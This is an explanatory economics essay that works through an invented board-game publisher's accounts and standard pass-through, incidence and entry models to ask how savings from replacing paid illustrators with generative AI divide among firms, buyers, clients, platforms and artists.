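# Who gains when firms replace paid artists with AI: prices, profits and the pressure to adopt

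## What is saved when a firm stops paying artists, and where the money can go

Generative AI is software that produces pictures, text, voices or music from written instructions. Companies constantly buy such things, including illustrations for games, photographs of restaurant dishes, and jingles with voiceovers for advertisements. They used to have to pay people to make new work of this kind. Since about 2022 they have been able to generate it with AI for less money, and many now do.

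When a firm replaces a paid artist with AI, the artist loses a fee, an AI company collects a much smaller one, and the firm initially keeps the difference. It may soon lose that saving if customers expect lower prices, a large client demands a discount, or a rival with the same software cuts its prices. The following example uses an invented publisher and round numbers to show where the money goes.

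### The publisher's accounts

The publisher sells 10,000 copies of an illustrated game at a *price* of $40 each. The *cost per copy*, which economists call marginal cost, is the $10 the publisher spends on printing, boxing and freight to supply one more copy. *One-off costs*, or fixed costs, do not depend on how many copies sell. They total $200,000, with $100,000 for art and $100,000 for design, editing and testing.

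The *markup* is the price minus the cost per copy, here $30. *Profit* is the markup times the number of copies, minus the one-off costs, which gives $30 × 10,000 − $200,000 = $100,000.

The publisher chose $40 because of how its customers respond to price. The number of copies it can sell, Q, depends on the price, p, as follows:

Q = 1000(70 − p)/3

Nobody buys the game at $70, and every $3 off the price brings in another 1,000 buyers. At a lower price the firm sells more copies but earns less on each, and its profit is highest at $40.

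| Price | Copies sold | Markup | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 | 12,000 | $24 | $88,000 | $216,000 |
| $37 | 11,000 | $27 | $97,000 | $181,500 |
| $40 | 10,000 | $30 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $43 | 9,000 | $33 | $97,000 | $121,500 |
| $46 | 8,000 | $36 | $88,000 | $96,000 |

*Consumer surplus*, in the last column, is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, added up over all buyers. The keenest player would have paid almost $70 and so gains nearly $30, while the least keen would have paid only $40 and gains nothing. The average gain is $15, or $150,000 across 10,000 buyers. This surplus never appears in anyone's bank account, but it is a real gain, and a lower price makes it larger.

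Now AI supplies the art for $10,000. If nothing else changes, one-off costs fall to $110,000, total costs fall by 30%, and profit rises by 90% to $190,000. This assumes that players like the new pictures as much as the old ones, no rival reacts, and the publisher keeps the price the same.

The invented publisher sells directly to players and so receives the full $40, but few real publishers do. *A Price Formula for Your Product (Direct and Retail)*, by the board-game publisher Stonemaier Games, gives the example of an expansion with a list price of $35. Most copies go to distributors, who pay $14 each.

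### Three ways of paying for art

The publisher in the example commissions its art, paying illustrators once for pictures it can print as often as it likes, so art is a one-off cost. Stonemaier Games puts art in the same class as graphic design and the moulds for plastic miniatures, and notes that the cost per copy of such items falls with every reprint. In the example, art averages $10 a copy over 10,000 copies and $5 over 20,000. Printing and shipping one more copy costs $10 at either print run, however much the publisher paid its illustrators.

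When work is made to order, the artist's fee is part of the cost of every sale. A studio that paints portraits from customers' photographs, for example, needs a new painting for each sale. If the painter charges $60 and AI does the job for $6, each sale costs the studio $54 less. The same work can be a cost per sale for the seller and a one-time cost for the buyer. A music studio pays a musician for each jingle it sells, while the shop that orders one pays once and plays it all year.

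A flat monthly fee for a library of stock pictures or an AI image service stays the same however many copies the firm sells, like a one-off cost that recurs each month. A royalty is a payment on each sale, so it is a cost per copy. An artist can receive both a one-off payment and a royalty. For example, Stonemaier Games offers illustrators a contract with an initial payment for the game's art and a 10% royalty on revenue if the company ever publishes a book of that art.

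Whether the cost of making images is fixed or variable also depends on what the firm counts as output. *Evolution in Action*, by the online fashion retailer Zalando, describes the move to AI images at its outlet business as "trading high variable costs for a fixed tech investment". Variable costs rise with output, which here means campaign pictures. If output is measured in jackets sold, a campaign's photography was already a fixed cost.

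### What art costs, and what the replacement costs

Art is a smaller expense in some real products than in the invented one. ludorum's *Tariffs and Pricing, Oh My!*, a small publisher's breakdown of its own costs from spring 2025, covers a $75 board game with a print run of 5,000. Manufacturing and ocean freight cost $20 a copy, royalties $7.50, and postage and payment fees about $20. Art, graphic design and prototyping together cost around $12,500, or $2.50 a copy. Even if AI removed 90% of that sum, a generous assumption since it includes prototypes, the saving would be $2.25 a copy. That would add nearly a fifth to the publisher's gross profit, which averages about $12 a copy after these costs but before salaries and overheads.

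Games with many illustrated cards are closer to the example. A good enough card illustration typically costs between $200 and $1,000, and a new set can need a hundred or more. Illustrating a hundred different cards therefore costs between $20,000 and $100,000.

The fee for the AI itself is often very small. Lok (2026), in *Slop or savour*, interviewed Singapore restaurant owners who now make their own food pictures. One used to budget around 2,000 Singapore dollars for a day of photography and now spends about 25 a month. Among larger producers, a Zalando vice president told Reuters that generative AI had cut the cost of producing images by 90%, according to The Star's *Zalando uses AI to speed up marketing campaigns, cut costs* (2025). In China, where studios make short dramas for phone screens, an AI version costs about 10% as much as one with live actors, according to Caixin's *China’s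 Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). The $10,000 in the example is based on these figures.

These figures may overstate the savings, because somebody still has to choose, check and correct the output. Another of the owners Lok met once spent 15 hours trying to get a single photograph right, and a subscription fee doesn't include that time. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* reports that the five people hired for the company's 2025 advert sorted through more than 70,000 AI clips in 30 days, an average of over 450 per person per day.

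*GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on real work tasks. In one subset, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to assess a result. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, some 90 times faster if nobody checks it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, uses these figures to calculate the speed-up when someone reviews the draft. If the reviewer accepts every draft, the job takes 113.5 minutes and the speed-up is about 3.6 times. A better model cannot increase that speed-up by much, because even an instant draft would need 109 minutes of review. If the professional instead does the task from scratch whenever the draft is not better than their own work, which was 61% of the time, the average job takes about 360 minutes and the speed-up is 1.12 times.

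Those tasks were professional work in general. A picture may be quicker to judge than a report, though it can be slow to fix. If the same ratios held for the publisher's art and everyone's time cost the same per hour, the AI art would cost between $28,000 and $89,000, and profit would be between $111,000 and $172,000 instead of $190,000. The published savings of 90% come from firms that are pleased with the switch and may not count their own staff's hours, so $90,000 is better treated as the high end of what the publisher saves.

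### Where the $90,000 can go

The illustrators lose $100,000, less whatever they earn in the time this frees. The publisher spends $10,000 of that money on the replacement. The remaining $90,000 can go to several places, usually more than one at once.

- Buyers can get it through a lower price. Economists call the share of a saving on each copy that reaches the price *pass-through*.
- Buyers can also get it as more or better work for the same price. Zalando (2026) said it could not previously afford to adapt its campaigns for all of its 27 markets. With AI it makes local versions, and 90% of the marketing content on its own site now comes from the technology. A board-game maker's statement on Gamefound, a crowdfunding site, likewise insists that the company uses AI to improve quality and not to decrease cost.
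- The firm's owners can keep it, as in the $190,000 above.
- A client can take it, where the maker works to order for another business. Some Singapore music studios say that budgets for their projects have fallen by up to 60% as AI spreads in music and voice-overs, according to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026). The studio's costs may be lower, but the client is the one paying less.
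- A platform, meaning a company that controls the route to the audience, can take it through its terms or its share of revenue.
- The AI supplier can take it through what it charges. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) describes a company that holds both positions. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the main short-drama app and also sells the video model that many producers use, and a large share of the industry's money now flows to it.
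- The remaining artists can get some of it, if the firm pays the people it keeps more, or if artists use the tools themselves and go on charging the old fee.

The early signs for that last group are poor. Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* reports that one Chinese production company offered its live-action directors the chance to move to AI dramas for about 30% less pay, and eight of the ten or so given the choice accepted. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that almost half the British illustrators surveyed by their trade association had lost work to generative AI, and that many of those still working described tighter budgets.

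### Two common claims

Some people who argue about AI art assume that the savings only enrich shareholders. Clawsome Gamer, a small games site, gives the example of the $70 that big publishers now charge for a new video game. It says publishers blamed that price on rising costs, then did not lower it when AI took over part of the writing, art and testing. "Shareholders cheer the savings," the site complains.

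Others argue that firms have no choice, because those that keep paying artists will lose to those that stop. In Automaton's *It’s important to assume every game company is now using AI*, the chief executive of the games company Nexon assumes that every games company uses AI and says that "the real question becomes: how do you survive?" Small publishers make a similar argument. Sorensen's *Art Pressure* describes independent role-playing game writers who must pay for art before they have sold anything, and who compete with the lavish books of the largest companies.

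A contributor to *AI art bans are going to ruin small 3rd party creators*, a discussion on a role-playing forum, applies this to a book of 100 monsters that might sell 100 copies. At $200 a picture, the bottom of the range for card art, the illustrations alone would cost $200 per copy sold. Another contributor disagreed, saying that a publisher who cannot afford a product's costs in effect "doesn't have a viable product", and that people managed to pay for art in 1996.

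Both claims are popular, sometimes with the same people, but they are in tension. If the publisher keeps the whole $90,000 it saved and still charges $40, it hasn't undercut a rival that still pays illustrators. If it cuts its price, it puts pressure on the rival, but part of the saving then goes to players instead of shareholders. Each claim could be right about a different market, and a firm can also lose customers for reasons other than price, as the monster book suggests.

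## How much of a cost saving reaches the price

Whether the publisher cuts its price depends on whether its cost per copy has fallen. Cheaper made-to-order art lowers that cost, but cheaper commissioned art leaves it at $10.

Suppose each copy of the game comes with a card showing the buyer's own portrait. The publisher pays $10 per copy, $7 to the illustrator and $3 for printing and freight. AI then draws the portrait for $1, and the cost per copy falls to $4. Players like the AI portraits as much as the illustrator's and respond to price as before. No other firm sells anything similar, so the publisher is a monopolist.

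Even as a monopolist, the publisher earns more by passing on half of its $6 saving per copy than by keeping all of it. If it kept the price at $40, it would sell the same 10,000 copies and earn $6 more on each, a gain of $60,000. Cutting the price to $37 loses it $3 on each of those copies, or $30,000, but brings in 1,000 new buyers. At the new cost it earns $33 from each of them, or $33,000 together. Its total gain is $63,000, and no other price gives it more. Before AI, it would have earned only $27 from each new buyer, or $27,000 together, which would not have covered the $30,000 loss, so it stayed at $40.

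The players gain $31,500. The 10,000 existing buyers save $3 each, and the 1,000 new ones, who would have paid between $37 and $40, gain $1.50 on average.

A monopolist keeps the whole saving only if cutting the price would not sell more copies. That could happen if every player were willing to pay exactly $40, or if the printer had no spare capacity.

### Pass-through and incidence

Pass-through is the change in price divided by the change in cost per copy. Here it is $3 divided by $6, or 50%. It is easily confused with *incidence*, which is how the total gain is split between buyers and sellers. Half the saving on each copy reached the price, but the players got only a third of the $94,500 total gain.

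That total is larger than the $60,000 the firm would have saved on its original 10,000 copies. The saving on 11,000 copies is $66,000. The other $28,500 comes from the extra 1,000 copies, which buyers value at $38.50 each on average, $28.50 more than the $10 each would have cost to supply before AI.

Published figures need some care because researchers often measure pass-through in percentages. *Cost pass-through* (2014), RBB Economics' review for Britain's competition regulator, separates *absolute pass-through*, the measure used here, from the *pass-through elasticity*, the percentage change in price for a 1% change in cost. The publisher's cost fell by 60% and its price by 7.5%, so its pass-through elasticity is only about 0.13, although its price fell by 50 cents for every dollar saved.

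The split of a cost saving doesn't depend on who receives it first. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this principle to work on taxes from the 1870s and extend it to firms with market power. If the publisher's cost stayed at $10 and each player got a $6 voucher for the game, the publisher would maximize its profit by raising the list price to $43, and players would pay $37 after the voucher. Sales, profit and consumer surplus would be the same as if the publisher's own cost had fallen by $6.

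### A market with many sellers

The standard theory starts from perfect competition, where there are so many sellers that none of them can influence the price. Say that buyers pay p for each copy and that sellers have an extra cost of t on each, so they are left with p − t. The price settles where the quantity that buyers want, D, equals the quantity that sellers supply, S:

D(p) = S(p − t)

Now let t fall by a dollar. The price falls by some fraction of a dollar, ρ, which is the pass-through. Sellers are left with 1 − ρ more on each copy, so they produce S′ × (1 − ρ) more, where S′ is the extra output per extra dollar. Buyers, facing a price that is lower by ρ, buy −D′ × ρ more. The two amounts must be equal, and solving for ρ gives

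ρ = S′/(S′ − D′) = 1/(1 + εD/εS)

Here εD and εS are the elasticities of demand and supply, the percentage changes in quantity demanded and supplied when the price changes by 1%. Buyers gain ρ on each copy and sellers gain 1 − ρ, so the ratio of buyers' gain to sellers' gain is ρ/(1 − ρ).

The side of the market that responds less to price gets more of a cost saving, just as it bears more of a tax. Suppose many small studios paint portraits to order, with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3. Pass-through is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, so if AI saves each studio $4 a portrait, the price falls by $3 and the studios keep $1. If the studios were short of staff and could hardly expand, with a supply elasticity of 1/3, pass-through would be 25%, so the price would fall by $1 and the studios would keep $3. If any studio could make any number of portraits at the same cost, pass-through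 would be 100% and buyers would get the whole saving.

### A market with one seller

A monopolist's gain works differently because it has already set the price that maximizes its profit, and small changes near that price hardly affect profit. At the old cost, a 30-cent cut from $40 would have reduced the publisher's profit by only about $30 out of $100,000. So when the cost per copy falls by a small amount, the monopolist gains almost exactly that amount on every copy it sells, whatever small change it then makes to its price. Buyers gain ρ times as much, so the ratio of their gain to the seller's is ρ instead of ρ/(1 − ρ).

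This also holds for a large saving if ρ is averaged over the whole fall in cost, weighted by the copies sold at each cost. As the publisher's cost falls from $10 to $4, sales rise steadily from 10,000 to 11,000, an average of 10,500. The firm gains $6 × 10,500 = $63,000, and players gain $3 × 10,500 = $31,500 from the $3 price cut.

Most markets are somewhere in between. Weyl and Fabinger cover them with a single formula, in which the ratio of buyers' gain to firms' gain is

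ρ/(1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

The degree of market power, θ, equals the markup as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. Under perfect competition there is no markup, so θ is 0 and the formula reduces to ρ/(1 − ρ). For the publisher, the markup is 75% of the price and the elasticity is 4/3, so θ is 1 and the formula reduces to ρ.

In Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make, θ is one divided by the number of firms. When products differ and firms compete on price, θ is the share of a firm's lost customers who leave the market altogether. If a publisher raises its price and loses 100 players, 75 of them to rivals' games, θ is 0.25.

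With straight-line demand and a constant cost per copy, a single firm passes on 50% of a cost saving to buyers. Under Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to sell, two firms pass on 67% and four pass on 80%. For every dollar the firms gain, buyers gain 50 cents with one firm, $1 with two and $2 with four. These figures apply when the firms are alike and all make the saving. If only some firms make it, prices usually fall less.

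### Why the shape of demand matters so much

The publisher's price fell to $37 because the example assumes a straight-line demand curve. Another common assumption is that the elasticity is the same at every price. With an elasticity of 4/3, such a curve also fits the publisher's original position of 10,000 copies sold at $40. The most profitable price on that curve is always four times the cost per copy, so when the cost falls from $10 to $4, the price falls from $40 to $16.

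A rule about markups explains the difference. At a monopolist's best price, the markup equals the number of copies sold divided by the number of extra buyers that each dollar off the price brings in. On the straight line, each dollar off always brings in 333 more buyers, so the markup grows with sales. It is 10,000/333, or $30, at a price of $40, and 11,000/333, or $33, at $37, so the firm keeps part of the saving. On the constant-elasticity curve, the number of extra buyers per dollar grows faster than sales do. Cutting the price from $40 to $37 brings in about 1,100 more buyers, while cutting it from $19 to $16 brings in about 6,900. The best markup therefore shrinks as the price falls.

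Economists call this property the curvature of demand, κ. It is the percentage by which the response of sales to a one-dollar price cut grows when sales grow by 1%. If a firm saves a dollar per unit and lowers its price by ρ, its most profitable markup rises by (1 − κ)ρ. The price cut and the rise in markup add up to the dollar saved, so ρ = 1/(2 − κ). *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (Koh, 2026) starts from this result to analyze markets with many firms and products. A third curve, exponential demand, has κ = 1, so the markup stays constant.

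| Shape of demand | Curvature κ | Pass-through | New price | Copies sold | Players' gain | Publisher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 50% | $37 | 11,000 | $31,500 | $63,000 |
| Exponential | 1 | 100% | $34 | 12,200 | $66,400 | $66,400 |
| Constant elasticity | 1.75 | 400% | $16 | 33,900 | $428,700 | $107,200 |

The publisher could not easily tell which row it is in. At $43, it would sell 9,000 copies if demand followed the straight line and about 9,080 if it followed the constant-elasticity curve, a difference that one good review could produce. Professional estimates have the same problem. Koh cites work on simulated breakfast-cereal data in which different demand models gave similar average elasticities and markups but very different predictions of pass-through.

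Weyl and Fabinger are more hopeful, and suggest looking at how much buyers' valuations differ. A niche product that a few people love and most ignore should have high curvature, while a practical product that saves everyone about the same amount of money should have low curvature. If willingness to pay were proportional to income, and the buyers were rich, the figures they quote for top incomes would imply a pass-through of between 150% and 300%. An illustrated game with devoted collectors looks more like the niche product, though this is a guess about collectors.

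*Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (Sangani, 2023) gives evidence against the $16 price. It studies petrol stations and several food products, where the amount of raw material in each unit sold can be measured exactly. If firms set prices at a fixed multiple of cost, a $1 rise in cost should raise the price by that multiple, which would be $4 for the publisher. In almost every case the price rose by about $1, including at firms with larger markups. If the publisher's price also changed one-for-one with cost, it would fall to $34.

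Sangani found that direct estimates of the curvature of demand are too low to explain one-for-one pass-through. One alternative explanation is that managers follow rules of thumb. The cost changes studied were also lasting and affected every seller, in markets very unlike games. Still, the evidence makes 400% pass-through hard to believe, and it suggests that assuming straight-line demand may understate how much of a saving reaches buyers.

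### Does competition raise pass-through?

In the Cournot example, adding firms raised pass-through from 50% towards 100%. This happens when demand is not too curved and each extra copy costs the same to make, though many people treat it as a general rule. With the constant-elasticity curve, adding a second firm with the same costs would lower pass-through from 400% to 160%. Buyers' gain for every dollar the firms gain would still rise from $4 to $8, which is another reason not to judge buyers' share by pass-through alone.

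Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that the rule can also fail with ordinary demand if marginal cost, the cost of one more copy, rises with output. Among markets with the same elasticity and curvature of demand, competition lowers pass-through whenever the curvature plus the elasticity of marginal cost is greater than 1. The elasticity of marginal cost is the percentage by which it rises when output rises by 1%. Putting straight-line demand with an elasticity of 2 into his formula gives these results.

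| Rise in cost per copy when output rises 1% | Pass-through, perfect competition | Pass-through, monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 40% |
| 1% | 33% | 33% |
| 2% | 20% | 25% |

When the saving lowers the price, firms sell more, and if each extra copy costs more to make than the last, the extra output cancels part of the saving. Competitive firms expand more than a monopolist, so they lose more of the saving.

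For AI art the constant-cost row is probably the most realistic, since the thousandth generated portrait costs about as much as the first. Costs could rise if a few skilled people have to check each picture and work overtime. Even then, comparing two markets doesn't show how pass-through changes when competition increases within one market, because the elasticity of demand changes with the price. Ritz finds that with straight-line demand and a marginal cost that rises in proportion to output, pass-through is the same in the two markets, but more competition within a single market still raises it.

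### Do prices fall as readily as they rise?

Prices often rise faster when costs go up than they fall when costs go down, but the calculations so far treat a $6 saving as a $6 cost increase in reverse. Sam Peltzman found this pattern in about two thirds of 242 markets, in a study that Ritz (2015) discusses in *The Simple Economics of Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through*. It appeared in competitive markets as well as concentrated ones.

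Peltzman thought this contradicted textbook theory. Ritz disagrees, because pass-through need not be the same at every level of cost. With logit demand, an S-shaped curve that economists often use, a monopolist's pass-through is the share of potential buyers who do not buy. When the cost falls, more people buy and pass-through drops. If half of 20,000 potential buyers buy the game at $40, a $6 rise in cost would raise the publisher's price by $3.15, while a $6 saving would lower it by $2.86.

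That gap is small, and other examples could produce a larger one. Ritz's model compares the old price with the eventual new one, so it cannot explain why prices take longer to fall than to rise. RBB Economics concluded from the evidence that differences in the pass-through of cost increases and decreases can matter in the short run but do not last, although Ritz notes that studies have found lasting differences in some markets. He also warns against treating slow price cuts as proof of weak competition, since they can occur with or without market power. Only pass-through above 100% is very informative about competition, because it rules out perfect competition under a wide range of assumptions.

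American import tariffs are a recent example. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. Some of it arrived quickly, but the part that worked through American producers' costs and markups took nine to twelve months. When the Supreme Court struck down tariffs in February 2026, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that companies would not cut prices nearly as quickly as they had raised them (Fortune, 2026). Robert Dolan of Harvard Business School offers a reason in NPR's *Trump's many tariff tools mean consumer prices won't go down, analysts say*. He says the tariffs forced sellers to try higher prices, and those whose customers kept buying learned that their old prices had been too low.

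A firm that saves money with AI doesn't learn how customers respond to a higher price, because its price hasn't gone up. But a publisher that switched to AI portraits in spring and still charges $40 in autumn may still change its price later.

### Do price points block pass-through?

Shops like prices such as $39.99, which seems to imply that a small saving will never reach the customer. Defendants in a court case about overpriced laptop batteries made this argument, saying that an overcharge of $2.16 could not have affected laptop prices because those prices move in bigger steps.

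Arduini (2026), in *Focal Pricing Constraints and Pass-Through of Input Cost Changes*, proves that price points leave expected pass-through unchanged. Most small cost changes don't affect the price, but the occasional one moves the firm to the next price point, and the price then changes by far more than the cost did. Suppose that price points are $10 apart, pass-through would otherwise be 100%, and costs rise by $12. The price then has a four in five chance of rising by $10 and a one in five chance of rising by $20. The average increase is $12, the same as with no price points.

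The proof requires that price points be evenly spaced, that pass-through be constant without them, and that the firm's cost be equally likely to lie anywhere in the range that leads to its current price. For a monopolist, the result is exact with straight-line or exponential demand and approximate with other demand curves.

How much of a saving reaches the price of a single product can depend on which prices the publisher considers. If it considers only $29.99, $39.99 and $49.99, then $39.99 is its best choice at any cost per copy from zero to about $20, so cutting that cost from $10 to $4, or even to zero, doesn't change the price. If it also considers $34.99, that becomes the better price once the cost falls below about $5. The same $6 saving then lowers the price by $5, compared with $3 if the publisher could charge any amount.

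Arduini accepts that the theorem can fail for a product whose maker designed it around its price point and has had only one small cost change since. Many games may fit that description in the year their publisher adopts AI. Across a large catalogue of titles with different costs, some prices would stay the same, others would drop to the next price point, and the average change would be close to what the theorem predicts.

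Buyers may also miss a price change that comes with a new product. Bai, Jaccard and Stumpner (2025), in *Tariff Pass-through into Retail Prices*, found that the tariffs of the US–China trade war barely changed the prices of items that kept the same barcode. The effect was much larger when they measured prices by weight across whole groups of goods, because most of it came from firms replacing one product with another. A publisher could pass on a saving in the same way, by keeping an old game at $39.99 and charging $34.99 for the next one.

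## Savings on one-off costs and savings on each copy

In the original example, AI cuts the publisher's art bill by $90,000 but leaves the cost per copy at $10. The argument that this saving won't lower the price has three premises.

1. The publisher charges whatever price earns it the most profit.
2. The art is a one-off cost, so it takes the same amount off profit at every price.
3. Players want as many copies at each price as before, and rivals carry on as they were.

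Cheaper art therefore adds $90,000 to profit at every price. At $37 or $43, for example, profit is now $187,000, still $3,000 less than at $40. The best price is still $40, so the publisher's owners keep the whole $90,000. The same reasoning applies to the drawings in a book or the effects in a film.

The second premise would be false under a different contract. If the illustrators had taken a royalty of $4 a copy instead of a fee, the cost per copy would have been $14 and the best price $42. Replacing them with AI would then lower the best price by $2.

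Competition authorities reason in a similar way. According to *Navigating potential inconsistencies in assessments of pricing incentives* (Nilausen, 2022), the European Commission's guidance to courts on cartel damages presumes that a cartel's customers are less likely to pass on an overcharge that raises their fixed costs, at least in the short run. Anyone who argues otherwise has to show it. In *If you don't know, you can pass* (2019), Oxera also expects higher pass-through when variable costs change.

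Nilausen, an economic consultant, objects that the Commission takes the opposite view when it investigates whether a dominant firm has priced too low. In those cases it assumes that a sensible firm's prices also cover its fixed costs, because otherwise the firm would eventually go out of business. The two views are compatible if they concern different questions. The $100,000 affects whether the game is worth making, but once the publisher has decided to make it, that sum no longer affects the best price.

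### Firms that add a margin to average cost

Many managers say they use *cost-plus pricing*, also known as full-cost pricing, rather than pricing in the way the first premise assumes. The firm works out the average cost of a copy, including a share of the one-off costs, and adds a percentage. The publisher's average cost is $10 plus $200,000/10,000, or $30, so its $40 price is also average cost plus a third. With AI art, the average cost per copy at 10,000 copies drops to $21, and the same rule gives a price of $28.

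Players would then pay $12 less. The publisher would sell 14,000 copies and make $142,000, which is more than the $100,000 it made before AI but $48,000 less than it would make by keeping the price at $40. If it recalculated its average cost at 14,000 copies, it would cut the price again under the rule, and repeating this would bring the price down to about $22.60. Its profit would then be about $89,000, less than when it paid illustrators.

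Surveys suggest that firms commonly set prices by adding a margin to total cost. Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu (2015), in *Average-cost pricing*, asked more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries how they set their main prices. Over a third said the market fixed them. Of those that added a margin to some measure of cost, 73% added it to total cost and the rest to variable cost. The share using total cost was lowest in publishing and printing, at 64.5%. Management And Accounting Web compared American surveys up to 2016 and found that full-cost pricing was still the most popular method, with market-based pricing a close second.

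Economists have argued about such answers since 1939, when Hall and Hitch interviewed 38 British businessmen and concluded that firms might not maximize profit at all. One reply was that the margin depends on demand, so a firm that follows the rule can still end up near its most profitable price. The European survey supports this, since 57% of the firms that priced from total cost said buyers' response to price was the most important influence on their margin. Such a publisher could switch to AI art, see that its players were still just as willing to pay $40, and raise its margin from 33% to 90%.

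Altomonte and colleagues also studied 473 American manufacturing industries from 1952 to 2009. Prices followed variable costs less closely where fixed costs were larger, as expected if firms set prices from average cost. But a firm with high fixed costs also needs a high markup, so even if it passes on every dollar of a change in variable cost, its price changes by a much smaller percentage than its variable cost does. The pattern could therefore appear even if firms don't set prices from average cost.

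Interviews show more clearly how managers apply their pricing rules. Liberty Street Economics' *How Businesses Set Prices* (2025) draws on conversations with 33 American executives and owners in 2021. Nearly all had a target margin, but almost none applied it mechanically. They watched their competitors, tested what customers would bear and accepted lower margins when sales were at risk. A property developer said strong demand had let the company raise prices by more than its costs had risen.

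About a quarter of the people interviewed, all in firms that make goods, said that higher labor costs had little direct effect on their prices because they tried to offset them with efficiency gains. Replacing illustrators with AI is one such gain, and a firm that thinks this way might use the saving to cover higher wages elsewhere. Buyers would then avoid a price increase but would not get lower prices.

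Firms may also follow their pricing rules more closely when costs rise than when they fall. De Fiore, Lombardi and Mangiante found in *The asymmetric and heterogeneous pass-through of input prices to firms' expectations* that Italian firms raised their prices after input prices increased, but that decreases had little effect. Some publishers probably do calculate prices from costs, and would charge less for their next game if the art cost less. The surveys and interviews together suggest that more of them would base the price on what similar games sell for and keep the savings.

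### Firms that aim to cover their costs

The price does fall if the publisher only wants to break even, as a museum, a charity or a hobbyist might. The lowest price that covers all the game's costs is about $22.70 with paid art and about $16.10 with AI art, so the whole saving goes to players, who gain about $110,000. A commercial publisher could also have to charge the break-even price if a rival was ready to release a nearly identical game whenever the price rose above average cost.

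A publisher that fears losses may charge more than its most profitable price. In the model that Altomonte and colleagues use to explain full-cost pricing, a firm maximizes profit but insists on a minimum expected profit per unit, since lenders may refuse to cover a shortfall and bankruptcy is expensive. Suppose the publisher insists on $11 a copy after all costs. At $40, its most profitable price, it would expect only $10, so it charges $45, the lowest price that meets the target. With AI art, it would expect $19 a copy at $40, so it can meet the target at that price and lowers its price to $40.

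Some indirect evidence suggests that caution plays a part. Across the seven countries, the share of full-cost pricers ranged from 62% in Britain to 84% in Spain, and it tended to be higher where more people said fear of failure kept them from starting a business. But seven countries is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

### Games that cost too much to make

Suppose a second game appeals to half as many players at every price. Its most profitable price is also $40, at which it would sell 5,000 copies and bring in $150,000 above the cost of printing and shipping. Nobody would publish it if the one-off costs were $200,000. If AI art lowers those costs to $110,000, the game becomes worth making, and the publisher earns a profit of $40,000 while players gain $75,000 in consumer surplus.

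Buyers get most of the benefit here even though no price has fallen, and price statistics would mostly miss it. No illustrator loses a fee on this game, because nobody would have hired one, but it may take sales from games that did use illustrators. The book of 100 monsters that might sell 100 copies is a smaller example.

### What happens when new sellers arrive

The third premise, that rivals carry on as before, becomes less plausible over time. If illustrated games become more profitable, more people will want to publish them. *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods* (Salop, 1979) sets out a standard model of what happens then.

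Salop places L buyers evenly around a circle of tastes and n sellers at equal distances around it. Each buyer wants one product, and their enjoyment falls in proportion to its distance from their ideal, at a rate of t dollars per full lap of the circle. Each seller pays a one-off cost of F plus c per copy.

Suppose one seller charges p and its neighbors charge r. Some buyer between the seller and a neighbor, at distance x from the seller, finds the two equally good:

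p + tx = r + t(1/n − x)

Solving for x, and counting buyers on both sides, gives the seller's sales:

L(r − p + t/n)/t

The seller's profit is this number times p − c, minus F, and it is highest when p − c equals r − p + t/n. Since all the sellers are alike, they charge the same price, and the markup is t/n. Each sells L/n copies. New sellers keep arriving until the markup on those copies only just pays the one-off cost, so that (t/n)(L/n) = F. This gives

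number of sellers = √(tL/F)

markup = √(tF/L)

Cutting the one-off cost by 75% leaves a quarter of it. The square root of a quarter is a half, so the markup halves and the number of sellers doubles.

With 80,000 players, a t of $160, and the publisher's original costs of $200,000 plus $10 a copy, the market has eight publishers, each selling 10,000 copies at $30 and breaking even. When all eight switch to AI art, the price stays at $30 at first and each makes a profit of $90,000. That profit attracts two more publishers. Entry stops at ten because an eleventh publisher would leave them all with a loss. Each of the ten sells 8,000 copies at $26 and makes a profit of $18,000.

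The players gain $400,000 altogether, because each pays $4 less and, with more games to choose from, gets one worth an average of $1 more to them. The publishers share $180,000. The illustrators lose the $800,000 that the original eight paid them, while the two newcomers spend $200,000 on design, editing and testing.

Some of the saving is wasted in this model. Under its assumptions, the market attracts twice as many sellers as would be best for buyers and sellers together, because much of a newcomer's income comes from customers who were already happy enough with another game.

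The price can also go up. The formulas assume that every buyer values the product highly enough for sellers to compete for the buyers between them. If valuations are lower, sellers may be just far enough apart that each charges the most its furthest customer will pay. When new sellers enter, the furthest customer is closer to a seller, so the product suits them better and they will pay more. Salop showed that in this situation higher costs lower prices in the long run, so cheaper art would raise them. Chen and Riordan found a similar pattern with a different model in *Price and Variety in the Spokes Model*, where more firms lower prices if buyers value the product highly and raise them if valuations are intermediate.

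### More products at the same price

In another standard model, entry doesn't affect the price. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), assume that buyers would rather have a little of everything than a lot of one thing, and that all products are equally close substitutes for one another. A new game therefore takes a few sales from every other product, but a 1% price rise still loses each firm the same percentage of its sales as before. The most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of the cost per copy, so the one-off cost doesn't affect it.

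The one-off cost does determine how many copies a firm must sell to break even. If the price is three times the $10 cost of each copy, it is $30 and the markup is $20, as in the circular market before AI. A publisher with one-off costs of $200,000 then needs to sell 10,000 copies, or 5,500 with AI art. If players spend a fixed $2.4 million a year on such games, the market can support 14 publishers at the lower threshold instead of eight.

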